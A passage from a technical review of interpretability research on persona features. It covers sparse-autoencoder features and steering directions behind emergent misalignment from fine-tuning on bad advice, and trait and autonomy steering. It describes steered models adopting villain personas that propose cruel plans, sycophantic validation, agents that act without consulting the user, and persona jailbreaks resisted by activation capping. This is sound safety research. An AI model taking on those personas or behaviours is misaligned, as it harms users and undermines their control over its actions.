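Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned both on bad medical advice and computed the change in average activation at the last token before the reply. From the 200 of 131,072 features most similar to this change, they picked ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment. Llama's ten included features for an evil persona and psychological manipulation, and Qwen's included features for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains.

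Their data allow a rough test of how well the ten features reconstruct the change in activation. Each feature has a cosine of 0.08 to 0.14 with the change. If the features are perpendicular to one another, together they capture about 11 percent of the change's squared length in Llama and 9 percent in Qwen. The weakest features align with the change no better than the best of 131,072 random directions would.

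Even so, setting the ten features to zero at one layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned replies without making the text incoherent. Some misaligned replies remained, so other features, or parts of the activation that the SAE misses, must also contribute. This is a rare test of several persona features at once. It shows that removing them weakens a character, but does not show whether adding them would create one.

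The ten features also rose in models trained on good medical advice, though by less. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled for this by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field. They studied four open models and three fields (medicine, law and security), and chose 25 to 39 candidate features per model by reading the labels of those that had changed most. They then steered the aligned models with one feature at a time:

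| Model | Candidates that induced misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 21.3% |

All the rates in the table come from models with no more than 10 percent incoherent replies. In three of the four models, one feature caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. Random features from the same group of 200 almost never caused any, so the effect depends on which feature the researchers add. The 62 percent rate is exceptional, since the average candidate reached only 2 to 5 percent in the three models with a random baseline.

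Gemma 3's strongest feature closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. The steered model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. Gemma 2's three strongest features produced three different characters in response to the same prompt. One wanted the whole world to worship it, another set rules for how men and women should behave, and the third tried to rally a mass movement.

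Vetter and colleagues confirmed that the size of a feature's change does not predict its steering effect. They also found that the features best at inducing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it in models fine-tuned on other fields. A feature can therefore induce misalignment without being the cause of it in a fine-tuned model. Restoring suppressed features worked well in this study too. Restoring a feature for the assistant's statements about its role cut the misalignment rate of Llama's medical model from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

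The full change in activations is much less sparse than the list of effective features. Between 7 and 27 percent of all features changed at least slightly, and even 7 percent of the smallest dictionary is about 9,000 features. A small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change, but many of the largest changes were in features related to prompt structure or particular tokens, with no obvious connection to character.

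Fine-tuning may make newer models less misaligned than older ones, which would leave less change to study. Domingues and colleagues scored each model's average change in misaligned behavior on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The average was 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, but only 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, the two most recent models in the study. The fine-tuning method left part of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its low score.

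### A single dense direction

Researchers can also restrict the training itself to one direction. A rank-1 adapter leaves one of the model's weight matrices, W, unchanged and adds a correction built from two trained vectors, r and u:

W′x = Wx + (r · x)u

Here x is the input to the matrix W, u is the direction the adapter adds, and r determines how much of it to add. If W writes to the residual stream, the adapter steers the model along u by an amount that depends on the context. Wang and colleagues describe how Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix.

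Soligo and colleagues (2025) then extracted a difference-in-means direction from a misaligned Qwen2.5 14B model that had such adapters. Adding the direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it improved the behavior of the misaligned model and two others fine-tuned from the same original. One dense direction can carry much of the change. As with the axes that describe many roles, describing that direction could still take many features. Arditi and Chen's ten features captured only about a tenth of the change in their models.

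Different training data also lead to different directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared the misalignment directions from four datasets in Qwen2.5 32B: insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. The activation space was first rescaled so that activations varied about equally in every direction. The cosines between directions from different datasets were then 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated training runs on insecure code. The rescaling had a large effect, lowering the cosine between finance and sports from 0.57 to 0.04.

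Removing directions had similarly specific effects. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misaligned replies from 21 to 10 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction did not reduce them. These models therefore do not all share one villain direction, and even the model's own direction accounts for only about half of the behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, and finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

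The success of rank-1 adapters may also reveal more about villains than about personas in general. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code, where a higher rank gives the adapter more freedom:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned replies | Insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The most restricted adapter produced the most misalignment but little of the insecure code in its training data. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that it had too little capacity to learn the coding habit separately, so it strengthened a malicious character already in the model. Each row comes from one training run, and smaller Qwen models showed no such pattern. If they are right, a rank-1 adapter would be much less effective at producing a character that the model doesn't already have.

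### An unusually easy persona

Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated the misalignment features, and found many profiles of dark characters and stories of domination near the top. The documents for Gemma 3's strongest feature focused most clearly on villains. Villains are common in fiction, so a model's training data contains far more about them than about gruff sea captains who teach arithmetic. A single feature is therefore less likely to produce the whole sea captain character.

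The tests also make a villain easy to recognize. A judge counts a reply as misaligned if it contains any of several kinds of malice, so all three of Gemma 2's characters qualify. But the captain has to be gruff, nautical and patient in the same reply. Suppose steering produces each of three properties in 60 percent of replies, independently. At least one will appear in 94 percent of replies, but all three will appear in only 22 percent. The usual questions also give a villain many chances to show malice, and because judges grade each reply separately, he can be a different villain in each one.

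Some of the influential features may not be specific to villains. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found a "provocative" feature that was the strongest driver of both broad misalignment and a quite different fault, validating a user's beliefs when the model shouldn't. Its most typical texts are heated political arguments. Someone looking for the parts of a persona would want shared features like this one, but would struggle to predict from its label that it also produces flattery.

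The adviser who is usually wrong is a better comparison for the captain. Models trained on subtly wrong advice almost never sound satirical, and part of their character is what they present as fact. None of the ten features reproduced this adviser, although one was enough to reproduce a cartoon villain.

Model diffing could directly test whether a short list of features can produce the captain. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on his arithmetic lessons and another on the same lessons in the assistant's voice, then compare the two copies' features. To run the test, they would steer the original model by adding the features that are stronger in the captain's copy and subtracting those that are weaker.

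## Steering personality with a small set of features

The most direct way to test whether a few features can produce a character is to steer the model with them and read what it writes. So far, researchers have done this mainly with single personality traits, especially the Big Five. They have used anything from one feature to a weighted sum over a whole dictionary. How they choose the features matters at least as much as how many they use.

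### Choosing and combining features

Researchers choose features on three kinds of evidence:

- Contrast: the feature is more active on text that shows the trait than on matched text that doesn't.
- Correlation: the feature's activation helps to predict a trait label or score, for example in a linear probe.
- Causal effect: adding the feature's direction changes the model's text in the intended way.

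Measuring contrast and correlation takes little compute, because one pass over the text scores every feature in the dictionary. Measuring causal effect requires generating new text for each candidate feature, so researchers usually make a shortlist by contrast first.

The simplest intervention adds the direction of one feature. With several features, a common choice is to weight each one by Δz, the change in its activation between the two sets of text. A trait also makes some features less active, so the sum can have a positive and a negative part:

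h′ = h + α₊ Σ |Δzᵢ| uᵢ − α₋ Σ |Δzⱼ| uⱼ

Each u is a feature's direction scaled to length 1. The first sum covers features that are more active when the trait is present, and the second covers features that are less active. For the captain, the first sum might include features for gruffness and seafaring, and the second might include one for the assistant's habit of reassuring people.

### One feature per trait

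Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for a single feature for each Big Five trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model. They had SAEs for every layer and searched in four steps:

1. Have a second language model write 500 pairs of sentences per trait. Both sentences describe the same situation, but one gives the reaction of a person high in the trait and the other that of a person low in it.
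2. Keep each feature that is active in at least 80 more sentences of one kind than of the other, and in at least 20 percent of one kind.
3. Steer the model with each remaining feature, at strengths from −5 to 5 times its maximum activation, while the model answers open questions about the trait.
4. Keep the features for which the answers stay coherent and move steadily from one end of the trait to the other. A language model judges this, and psychologists check its verdicts.

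After steering, the psychologists accepted only 138 of the 723 candidate features in a test set (19 percent). One conscientiousness feature was active in 88 percent of the conscientious sentences and 10 percent of the careless ones, yet steering with it produced a promise to remain "calm and focused" at every strength.

Zhang and colleagues then picked one feature per trait and gave the steered model a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that chose a high-trait option, with steering up and then down:

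| Trait | Unsteered | One feature, up / down | Difference in means, up / down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 / 62.8 | 80.7 / 42.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 / 82.9 | 71.5 / 76.3 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 / 39.7 | 29.5 / 14.3 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 / 10.2 | 92.9 / 12.7 |
| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 / 51.6 | 61.4 / 35.2 |

Every feature moved its trait in both directions, although openness barely changed. The dense vectors moved agreeableness and openness much further, but they lowered conscientiousness and extraversion in both steering directions. The 92.9 percent for neuroticism means little, because only 14 percent of the answers at that setting were valid. In a published example, the model repeats until the text ends that it feels stuck. With single features, 94 to 99 percent of answers were valid, about the same as without steering.

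The comparison favors the features because the researchers selected each one for its steering effect, but applied the dense vector at that feature's layer and at a fixed strength taken from earlier work. A weaker neuroticism vector, or one from another layer, might have worked without making the text incoherent.

### Sets of features for and against a trait

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, steered the same model with positive and negative sets of features at layer 19. They averaged the activations for each set of prompts, such as "outgoing" and "reserved", encoded the two averages separately and subtracted the codes. This avoids the misleading feature lists that come from encoding a difference vector, but it can miss features that activate strongly but rarely. Suppose a barnacle feature's input, before ReLU, is 5 on 1 percent of the captain's samples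 and −2 on the rest. The average input is −1.93, so the feature is zero in the encoded average, whereas encoding each sample and then averaging the codes would give 0.05.

They then searched for the best number of positive and negative features and the best strength for each group. The search rewarded text that resembled reference texts for the trait and penalized a loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best settings it found had 9 positive and 4 negative features for extraversion, and 18 and 21 for conscientiousness. Shorter lists might do nearly as well. For openness, the best setting had 25 positive features, the top of the initial search range, so a longer list might have scored higher. The paper doesn't name the features, so it's hard to tell what the 13 for extraversion have in common.

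Language models and people then compared steered journal entries with unsteered ones and chose the entry that showed more of the trait. A result counted as correct if they picked the steered text more than 80 percent of the time:

| Trait | Correct, language models | Correct, people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
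| Openness | 50% | 30% |

The study doesn't give standardized effect sizes, so these detection rates are the closest substitute. Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. At a positive strength of 30, a neurotic journal entry broke down into fragments about an assistant's thoughts. Courtis and Hu tuned one trait at a time and did not measure the effect on the other four.

Steering had the weakest effect on openness in both studies, although they used different SAEs. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models are already so open that steering can add little. The questionnaire results count against this, because the unsteered model chose the open answer only 52 percent of the time and a dense vector could move that figure by 26 points. It seems more likely that the chosen features miss much of what the dense vector contains.

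### Five traits, one change in behavior

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) chose features by correlation instead. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which combines standard attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text. The traits concern how a model acts when it can use tools: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, boldness) and deference to the user.

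For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe to tell high-trait prompts from low-trait ones by the activations of 16,384 features. The probe assigns every feature a weight w, and the steering vector is the sum of the decoder directions with those weights:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

A minority of the features accounts for most of each sum. For autonomy, 48 features account for half of the vector's squared length and 315 for 95 percent. For tool use, the figures are 113 and 595. Yap calls these vectors extremely sparse, which is fair relative to the dictionary but less so relative to the residual stream, which has only 2,048 dimensions. Yap steered only with the full vectors, so it is unknown whether the top 48 features would have been enough to steer autonomy.

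The autonomy vector worked well. In 50 tasks, the unsteered model mostly asked the user for help. At strength 2, its requests to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, and its other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, an increase of about one standard deviation. But each of the five vectors affected some other trait at least as much as its own, and the deference vector made the model less deferential. Although the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.09, Yap concludes that they all act on one disposition, whether to go ahead or ask the user.

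Part of this pattern comes from how autonomy was measured. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a run in which the model used no tools also counted. In its best reported setting, the risk vector left 70 percent of tasks without a tool call, yet it had one of the two largest effects on autonomy.

The risk vector also shows that choosing features by correlation can be unreliable. Its probe and the tool-use probe used the same SAE and layer and predicted their labels about equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but the tool-use vector made the model act more, while the risk vector only made it do less. The autonomy vector had no significant effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing, so this model seems to choose between asking and acting while it reads the prompt.

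### Why a well-labeled feature may not steer

A feature can respond to a concept in the text without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they strongly activated the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and found the listed token that then ranked highest among the model's predictions. The score is the rise in

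P = (1 − r/V)p

where p is that token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary.

One layer 8 feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. Few of the 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, those in the last third typically had high output scores, and those in between tended to score low on both.

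Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold over the figures published for AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. The gain over their own unfiltered results was smaller, with the average score rising from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at the other. The filter only removes features and doesn't supply better ones, so if the dictionary's only gruffness feature steered badly, the captain would lose his gruffness.

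The output score may be the wrong filter for personality features, because it is high for features that make particular words more likely, such as "hair" or "barnacle". Gruffness affects the model's choice among many words, which a list of 20 tokens may not capture. The five features in *Mechanistic Knobs* come from layers 6 to 13 of a 32-layer model. Output scores in those layers would probably be low if the Gemma pattern holds, but four of the features clearly changed their traits. The conscientiousness feature doesn't look like a trait feature from its activations, since 86 percent of the strongest ones fall on full stops.

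Steering strength can also change what a feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma 2 2B feature whose strongest examples are disclaimers about being an AI. Subtracting it at moderate strength cut disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent of replies, as the label suggests. But every reply also used the voice of a collective "we", up from 6 percent, and the text stayed as varied as before. In Qwen3 1.7B, adding a disclaimer feature made disclaimers rarer and produced the persona of a contemplative philosopher, though most of those replies were repetitive. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent persona switch of this kind. The screen doesn't show that such switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change Qwen's style also made its text repetitive.

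The researchers also tested how features combine, using three nearly perpendicular Qwen features for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. When the researchers subtracted all three at the same strength, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes, which nobody could have predicted from the features' separate effects. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 1 of 90 for a single feature pushed about as far and 6 of 2,400 for random directions. Five other sets of three features never produced the codes in 360 replies, though they damaged the text in other ways.

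### Side effects, and a first repair

Researchers noticed early that steering with a feature changes more than its label suggests. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed related to social bias or political views. Accuracy on general knowledge held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Within it, a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for anti-abortion views moved answers about immigration by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration moved them by only 3.9 percent. A feature for neutrality, however, reduced bias on all nine dimensions of the main test.

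Steering can also make a model less capable. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. The model then refused more safe requests. It also scored worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning, even though it refused none of the test questions.

In *Mechanistic Knobs*, the personality features also affected social skills. Turning extraversion up raised the model's expressive skill score from 44.7 to 52.1 percent and lowered its goal regulation score from 38.9 to 28.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues regard such trade-offs as evidence that the features work like human traits. The match is looser than they suggest, because turning agreeableness up did not change anger management or ethical competence, and turning neuroticism up improved social warmth. Some tests were also very small. The artistic skill scores of 61.5 and 76.9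 percent match 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, tried to design side effects out. They had found features with effects quite unlike their labels. One was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made Gemma 2 2B write the digits of years. Their method, SAE-targeted steering, therefore starts from measured effects. They steered the model with 50,000 different vectors, recorded how each one changed the average feature activations in the generated text, and fitted a linear map:

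y ≈ xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, y is the list of changes across all features, and b is the part of the change that doesn't depend on which vector they add. To raise feature j, they use

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction that raises feature j most. The second subtracts the direction that produces the common side effects. A judge model rated short continuations for how well they matched the target and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a score from 0 to 1:

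| Target | Single feature | Difference in means | Targeted vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Praise | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Average of nine targets | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Targeted vectors did best on average, but on praise, one of the targets closest to a character trait, they barely beat steering with the feature itself. The method also moves away from sparse steering, since it uses a single feature to specify the goal but a dense vector to reach it. Its success suggests that features may work better for describing the desired character than as the components to add when steering.

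### How success changes with the number of features

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) measured how steering success depends on k, the number of features used. They ranked features in four ways, steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with the top 100 to 1,500, and tested sentiment, detoxification and conflicts between sources of knowledge. As k increased, success generally rose quickly, then leveled off or fell.

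The highest-ranked features were not always the best set. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50, drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to feature splitting, which can give low ranks to features that would steer well. To correct for this, they added the features most similar in direction to the highest-ranked ones, giving weaker matches less weight. This improved success by about 1 percentage point on Gemma 2 2B and 2 points on Llama 2 7B, averaged over the three tasks and four rankings. Simply using ten times as many features made results worse on detoxification with Gemma.

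Even the shortest of these lists has 100 features, so the curves don't show what 5 or 20 would do. No published study appears to plot such a curve for a full persona. A curve for the captain would have to start at one feature and use topics that weren't used to choose the features. Researchers would also need to retune the steering strength for each number of features, because adding features usually makes the steering vector longer. At a fixed strength, the curve would mix the effect of more features with the effect of stronger steering.

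### Personality or vocabulary

A high trait score may only mean that the model uses words associated with the trait. The questionnaire in *Mechanistic Knobs* partly reduces this risk, because the model chooses between fixed answers instead of writing its own. But the agreeableness feature is most active on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", so steering with it might just make the model favor answers that contain those words. A model can also choose agreeable answers on a questionnaire and still be curt in conversation.

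Free text is easier to misjudge. Courtis and Hu warn that discussing openness is different from showing it, yet they tuned their features by similarity to reference texts, which could favor either. Their definition of conscientiousness for the judges included "work-related experiences". In one steered entry, the writer calls work "kind of a mess" and then writes enthusiastically about spreadsheets. Judges could have recognized such an entry by its subject, so the 98 percent detection rate doesn't show that steering made the writer more organized.

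Automatic judges can also be too lenient. When a language model assessed the 723 candidates in *Mechanistic Knobs*, it accepted 286, but the psychologists rejected 183 of those. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where the standard checks for broken text detected no degeneration, although word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. A steered model that keeps repeating phrases associated with a trait could therefore pass as both in character and coherent.

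A persona's actions are harder to imitate through word choice alone. Yap's autonomous model ran code and searched the web where the original model had asked for help, which a change in vocabulary could not produce. The captain persona can be tested in the same way, because he won't give the answer to 7 × 8 until the child has tried. A judge could read his lessons with the sailor's talk removed and check whether he still waits for the child to try.

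## Control that depends on context

A steering vector is the same at every token, whether it combines 20 features or thousands. The captain's vector pushes the activation equally far in the same direction when the child tells a joke, makes a threat or asks for 7 × 8, and after right and wrong answers alike. The model's behavior can still vary, because later layers respond to the push together with the rest of the activation.

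Take the earlier captain who is gruff at strength 2 after wrong answers and not at all after right ones. If half the answers are right, a fixed push of 1 matches his average gruffness but is off by 1 every time. A steering rule can depend on context in three ways:

- The strength changes: h′ = h + a(h)v. The direction v is fixed, but the amount a depends on the activation, so gruffness can be 2 after a wrong answer and 0 after a right one.
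- The features change: h′ = h + Σwⱼdⱼ, where the sum covers a set of features chosen for the prompt, such as sea features for a story and teaching features for a sum.
- The direction changes: h′ = h + v(h). Gruffness toward a child might be a different direction from gruffness toward a rival captain.

The idea that a persona has fixed components conflicts with context-dependent behavior only if the direction itself changes. The captain's varying gruffness requires a nonlinear rule, but a single direction can still represent it.

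### A floor along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues designed to keep a model in its default character, changes only the strength. Let v be the Assistant Axis (the default Assistant's average activation minus that of other roles), scaled to length 1, and let τ be the lowest allowed position along it:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If h · v is 8, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

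The need for a push varies from message to message. In simulated conversations, the content of the latest user message was a good predictor of where the next response fell on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Technical questions kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the models reflect on themselves moved them away. A constant push strong enough for an emotional disclosure would be unnecessary for a coding question. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the risk to the model's capabilities as the reason to avoid a constant push.

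To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured positions along the axis in 912,000 samples of default and role-play responses. They tried four percentiles and got the best trade-off with the 25th, which is close to the default Assistant's average. A floor there probably shifts about half of the Assistant's ordinary responses slightly, so capping applies more often than its description as a limit on abnormal activations suggests.

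Capping helped only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a harmful persona, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60 percent according to the paper, or roughly 50 percent according to Anthropic's summary. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so even a 60 percent reduction would leave a rate of 26 to 35 percent. Lu and colleagues report no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved scores. They chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones.

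Capping shows that a variable push along one dense direction can keep a model in a character it already has. It does not show that a persona needs several directions or a direction that changes. But a position on a single axis leaves much of a character undetermined. Angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the model gave more harmful responses as a demon. A floor along the Assistant Axis would also pull the captain out of his role, so keeping him in it would require a floor along his own vector.

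### Trait strengths that change with each reply

Feng and colleagues vary the strengths of several directions at once. Before each reply, the model uses the user's message and a description of the persona to predict a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each Big Five trait. The method ignores coefficients within 0.5 of zero and adds the other trait vectors, weighted by their coefficients.

One test persona is Marcus Johnson, a food truck owner who is invited to join a trade association while his line of customers is growing. Without steering, he replies politely and at an even pace, but with steering he begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and says he is swamped. Across 800 such scenarios, steered replies won up to 91 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

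The trait directions stay fixed, so this is evidence only for varying their strength. The control is also mixed, because the vectors adjust Marcus's mood while the written profile supplies his name, trade and history.

### Choosing features to suit the prompt

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, select SAE features separately for each prompt. Their goal is to make responses more like those people prefer, not to create a persona. They use one SAE in an early or middle layer to describe the prompt and another in a later layer to steer:

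1. Collect about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each prompt feature, record which response features are more common in the preferred responses, and which in the rejected ones, when that prompt feature is unusually frequent.
2. For a new prompt, take the 32 features active on the largest share of its tokens and add up their records.
3. Select the 16 response features most associated with rejected responses.
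4. At each generated token, weaken whichever of the 16 are already active, stopping at zero.

The table compares this method with a fixed set of features and with a dense direction. Each cell gives the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, followed by the score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed features | Dense direction | Features chosen by prompt |
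| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 / 17.5 | 3.49 / 9.3 | 4.32 / 16.9 | 4.39 / 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 / 21.1 | 4.33 / 13.6 | 4.36 / 18.9 | 5.02 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 / 13.5 | 3.24 / 8.6 | 4.48 / 13.0 | 4.86 / 17.8 |

The fixed features made every score worse, while the prompt-dependent ones improved five of the six. But the selection varied less than the method's design suggests. On the first turn of MT-Bench, every feature the method weakened in Gemma 2 9B came from the same list of 50. Much of the advantage may therefore come from editing only features that are active on the current token. Editing features from the fixed list of 50 only when they are active would show how much the prompt-based selection adds.

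The method would need changes before it could produce the captain. It can weaken active features for polite phrases, but it can't introduce seafaring where no sea feature is active. Wedgwood and colleagues also tried strengthening features, but that alone gave poor results. One of the five features they weakened most is for first-person statements of views or experiences, which the captain needs to talk about his forty years at sea.

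### Moving toward a prototype

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* changes both the strength and the direction as it steers. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head computes a vector called a query, which determines which tokens it draws on. The study's authors, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, trained a small SAE on each head's queries and averaged the codes for each target behavior into a prototype cₖ. They then moved the current code z toward the target prototype c_T in small steps:

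z ← z + η∇log P, where P = exp(−‖z − c_T‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²)

The gradient is 2(c_T − ΣPₖcₖ), where Pₖ, the weight of prototype k, is largest for the prototypes closest to z. Each step is therefore a combination of fixed differences between prototypes. With only two behaviors, the direction is always c_T minus the other prototype, and only the strength varies. The rule is nonlinear but uses few directions. Those directions may still involve many features, because each prototype averages many examples and the objective doesn't limit how many entries of z change.

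In one experiment, the researchers steered feedback on answers to C++ programming questions toward six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. A language model had written the answers, most of them with deliberate errors. A judge model identified the intended level this often:

| Steering method | Correct level |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed vector, sparse queries | 17% |
| Optimization, dense queries | 21% |
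| Fixed dense vector, residual stream | 22% |
| Optimization, sparse queries | 25% |

If steering had no effect, the average would be one in six, or 17 percent, so the fixed sparse vector had almost no effect. Optimization helped, but control remained weak, and an ordinary dense vector did nearly as well. On a test of truthfulness, optimizing dense queries without an SAE gave better scores than fixed vectors and changed the model's next-token probabilities much less. Adapting the steering to the context can therefore help even without sparse features.

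### Three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads where persona directions arise. They extracted difference-in-means vectors for six traits, including evil, humorous and passionate, at many points inside Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, the direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer. They scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution and the layer's full trait vector. The same three heads, which the researchers named Style Modulation Heads, scored highest for every trait.

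When Qwen was given a system prompt to elicit a trait, switching off the high-scoring heads in this layer and two others sharply reduced the trait, while switching off random heads did not. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable. Prompted traits therefore seem to depend on these heads too.

The main experiment compared five places to steer. For each, Izawa and colleagues averaged the highest trait scores the model reached with coherence of at least 80 out of 100. For humor in Qwen, this average was 61 for steering the three heads and 18 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. Across the six traits, each strengthened and suppressed, steering the heads was best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

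Steering at the heads still adds a fixed sum. A head's output passes through a fixed matrix W before it joins the residual stream, so adding a constant vector u to the head adds the constant vector Wu to the stream. The experiment shows that the part of the original vector contributed by three heads is a better fixed vector than the whole. This is evidence against the need for context-dependent control, at least for single traits. The vector comes from only a few heads, but describing it could still take many SAE features. The relevant heads may also be more spread out in larger models, since Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B had them in several layers.

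### Nonlinear rules for several traits

The case for nonlinear control is most direct for combining traits, where adding vectors tends to fail. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to classify activations by tone or debating style. Their method, K-Steering, moves the activation along the gradient that raises the network's scores for all the desired attributes. This gradient depends on the activation, so the steering direction can differ from one activation to another.

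A second classifier, applied to the model's final layer, usually detected the desired attributes more strongly after K-Steering than after steering with averaged vectors. But this classifier had the same design as the one used for steering, which may favor K-Steering. A language model also judged the text for the 15 combinations where the classifier saw the largest differences. It chose K-Steering in 10, but chose the averaged vectors in 3 of the 5 combinations with three attributes. When both methods acted on every layer, neither was clearly better.

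*ORBIT* reports a further comparison using a rule with fixed trait directions. For each trait, it measures the activation's position s along the trait's direction and computes g = max(0, −s). If a token is at −2 for gruffness and +1 for seafaring, g is 2 for gruffness and 0 for seafaring, so only gruffness needs correcting. The method then rotates part of the activation toward the g-weighted sum of the trait directions, keeping its length the same, and can add a small extra push. Each trait contributes two directions, so the rotation for two traits takes place in at most four dimensions. Averaging the judge's scores (out of 10) over three models gives:

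| Target | Unsteered | Summed vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tones | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Three tones | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Two traits | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Three traits | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

K-Steering, which has the most flexible directions, barely changed the scores. ORBIT did much better than addition on traits such as deception and humor, but hardly better on three tones. ORBIT also acts at every layer, while summed vectors usually act at only a few, so the comparison doesn't show how much varying the push with context helps. Its designers think acting at every layer explains the gain on traits that are hard to steer. Even the best trait scores were below 4, so the traits were still faint.

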